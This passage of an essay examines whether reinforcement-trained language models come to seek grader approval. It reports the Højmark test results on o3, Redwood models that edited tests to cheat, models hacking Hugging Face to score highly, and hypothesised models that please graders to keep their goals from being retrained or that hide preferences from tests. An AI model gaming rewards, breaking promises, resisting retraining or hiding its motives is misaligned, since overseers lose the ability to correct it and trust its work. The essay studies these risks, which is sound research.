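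Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the gap in the grader's favour grew from the earliest version to the latest, whichever authority opposed the grader. Gaps between other pairs of authorities changed little, so the later versions had not simply become more responsive to everyone's preferences. The growth was clear on short Python problems but weaker and less certain on some other tasks.

The researchers then replaced coding style with honesty. In one task, the model must promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, although it needs the tool to finish the job. This table shows how often it broke the promise, with each figure based on about 300 attempts.

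| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing the task, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version followed the grader in both conditions. In the second it kept its promise 91 per cent of the time, and someone who saw only those results might have called it honest. Højmark and colleagues found the same pattern in a task that tempts the model to falsify reports to a regulator. However, both sets of documents made the early version break its promise much less often than before, probably because they made honesty more prominent, so the difference between the two copies is more informative than either rate alone.

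The researchers checked that the gap measures what a model aims at by training three copies of an open model, gpt-oss-120b, each to please a different authority. On short Python problems, the test identified the right authority every time. On three other sets of tasks, the copy that should have favoured users leaned slightly towards the grader. Højmark and colleagues attribute this to incomplete training, since the original model already favoured the grader. The result could also mean that the test exaggerates the grader's influence, but a constant exaggeration would not explain why the gap grew between versions of o3.

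A more independent check came from two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained on coding tasks. Both had learned to cheat by editing the tests. This training raised the average grader gap on one point of style from 33 to 86 points in gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5. Redwood's researchers already had the impression that gpt-oss-120b learned to seek reward faster than Kimi K2.5. The invented documents never mentioned editing tests, so the models had apparently learned something more general than that trick.

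The o3 evidence comes from a single run of one family of models, mostly on short programming tasks. The extra training might also have changed the models in unintended ways, and the models did not always recall the invented facts while working. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to repeat the study on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. A null result like this is hard to interpret because the model may not be reward-seeking, or the documents may have failed to change its beliefs.

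The test may also stop working. In the online discussion of *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, a reader asked whether the test works only because developers do not yet use it in training, so models have had no reason to distrust the documents they learn from. Højmark and colleagues also worry that more capable models might notice the planted belief and hide their preferences.

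### Why variety may not help

Moving the coin in a few training levels corrected many agents, because running right then earned less reward than seeking the coin. Correcting reward-seeking the same way would require tasks in which aiming at approval earns less reward than doing the work. But the grader's approval determines the reward, so a model that correctly predicts what its grader will approve never gets less reward by aiming at approval.

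Suppose a grader misjudges 20 of 1,000 tasks, accepting a shortcut and rejecting honest work in each. A model that does every task properly earns 980 points, and a model that anticipates the grader earns 1,000. The unusual cases here favour the proxy, the grader's approval, whereas in CoinRun they favoured the intended goal. A model that anticipates the grader badly loses points, for instance when the grader catches a faked result, and training then teaches it to predict the grader better or to do honest work when it expects a careful check.

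How variety affects a trait depends on why the trait spreads during training. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, presents a mathematical framework for measuring the pressures that make some of a model's traits more common during reinforcement learning.

*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses a related idea, the Price equation, with which biologists calculate how selection changes the average level of a trait. In a simple version for training, where the step size is how strongly each update favours rewarded answers:

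change in trait level = step size × (average of trait × reward − average trait × average reward)

Suppose 50 of 100 answers are correct and earn 1 point each, while the rest earn nothing. A polite opening sentence, which the grader ignores, appears in 30 of the correct answers and 20 of the wrong ones. The average of politeness × reward is 0.3, and politeness and reward each average 0.5, so their covariance is 0.3 − 0.25 = 0.05. With a step size of 0.5, the share of polite answers rises from 50 to 52.5 per cent. In Sober's terms, this is selection of politeness but not selection for it. *Trait Hitchhiking* reports the same effect in a small simulation, where a trait that did not affect the reward became more common when it accompanied good answers and less common when it accompanied bad ones.

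Politeness might correlate with success in one environment and failure in another, so training in varied environments would tend to cancel its advantage, just as it removes the goal "go right". But satisfying the grader correlates with success in every environment, because the grader defines success.

*Physics of RL*, a post that presents a toy model, hypothesizes that more variety might even encourage reward-seeking. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a model makes 10,000 attempts in total. In each environment, one attempt out of 100 uses a trick that works only there. In any environment, the model thinks about what the grader wants in one attempt out of 10,000. Both methods always earn the reward.

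| Number of environments | Attempts in each | Rewarded uses of each local trick | Rewarded uses of thinking about the grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 100 | 1 |
| 100 | 100 | 1 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.1 | 1 |

As the number of environments grows, the model gets less practice at each trick but the same amount of practice at thinking about the grader. If it thought about the grader half as often, it would need 200 environments instead of 100 for the two amounts of practice to be equal. On logarithmic scales, the boundary where they are equal is a straight line, and the boundary in the post's own model is nearly straight. The argument requires that what the model learns about graders in one environment carries over to others.

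Commenters on *Physics of RL* pointed out that arithmetic and abstract reasoning also carry over, and neither is reward-seeking. The same is true of working out what the user wants and doing it. If the model succeeds at this in one attempt out of 10, it gets 1,000 rewarded uses of this method in every row of the table, far more than it gets from thinking about the grader. Variety explains why a model might give up local tricks, but not why it would choose approval over the task. Whether it does depends on how often the grader makes exploitable mistakes, how many tasks are too hard to do honestly, and what the model tended to do before reinforcement learning began.

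Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* studies this starting point and describes "rich-get-richer" dynamics. A behaviour that is common at the start has more chances to earn reward, so it tends to become more common still. A model that begins by trying to do what people ask may therefore keep doing so, unless faulty graders keep rewarding something else.

Theories of content also disagree about this case. Millikan looks for the condition that held in as many past successes as possible. In the model's past successes, the grader always approved the work, but the work was only usually good, so her theory would favor approval as the content of the model's goal. Papineau would ask which effect was the model's own part in the process. The model repairs the program and the grader approves it, so the goal would be a repaired program. This answer is harder to defend if many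 of the model's rewards came from programs that only looked repaired.

### Other motives that fit the training

In 2025, Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research generalised the problem in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*. They argue that we should expect AI systems to have patterns of thought, including motives, that cause behaviour which gets those patterns selected. They note that people have used this kind of reasoning to support very different predictions. Some expect models to pursue reward for its own sake. Others think reward shapes a mixture of habits for different situations, with no overall aim at reward. Still others expect an almost arbitrary long-term goal.

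A model with a long-term goal might please its grader to avoid further training that would change that goal. It would have a positive grader gap on Højmark's test, as would a model that wants approval for its own sake. Højmark's definition deliberately covers both.

Reward also has later effects, since it changes the model's weights and the resulting model may go into use. The corresponding chain for the frog ran from catching food to digesting it to leaving descendants. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that wanting a high reward in the current task is one possible motive, and that nearby motives are at least as plausible. A model might, for example, care about whether its present tendencies survive training.

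*Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* explains that a model's motive matters even if it makes no difference in training, because models that behave identically in training can behave very differently once deployed. The post acknowledges that the framework leaves out reflection and deliberation, through which a model might change its own motives. Meinke gives an example of reward-seeking leading to new behaviour, an incident in which models hacked into the AI platform Hugging Face. Meinke argues that training had surely not rewarded that particular action, but that the models took it in pursuit of a high score.

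The "persona selection model" from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, helps explain how a model could learn to care about the task. It describes a language model as like an actor or author who can produce many characters, including the assistant that users talk to. If training strengthens the character of a conscientious worker, the model might do the job well because such a person would. The late version of o3 is evidence against this on the promise-keeping task, since a conscientious worker would not break a promise to satisfy a grader. But that version had received no safety training, so the result does not show that released models behave the same way.

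Meinke thinks that models now tend to become reward-seeking, but Højmark's test has given mixed evidence so far, with growth in o3 and no effect in Olmo. *From personas to intentions towards a science of motivations* argues that watching models on familiar kinds of input cannot separate motives that produce the same behaviour, and recommends studying models' internals and intervening on them. Højmark and colleagues cite one such experiment from Anthropic, in which researchers weakened a representation of the grader inside Claude Fable 5 during training. The model's behaviour changed and its reward fell, so the representation had been helping it earn reward. This does not show that the model wanted approval, because a model that only wanted to do the task could also use what it knew about the grader, much as a student can read the marking criteria to learn what a question requires.
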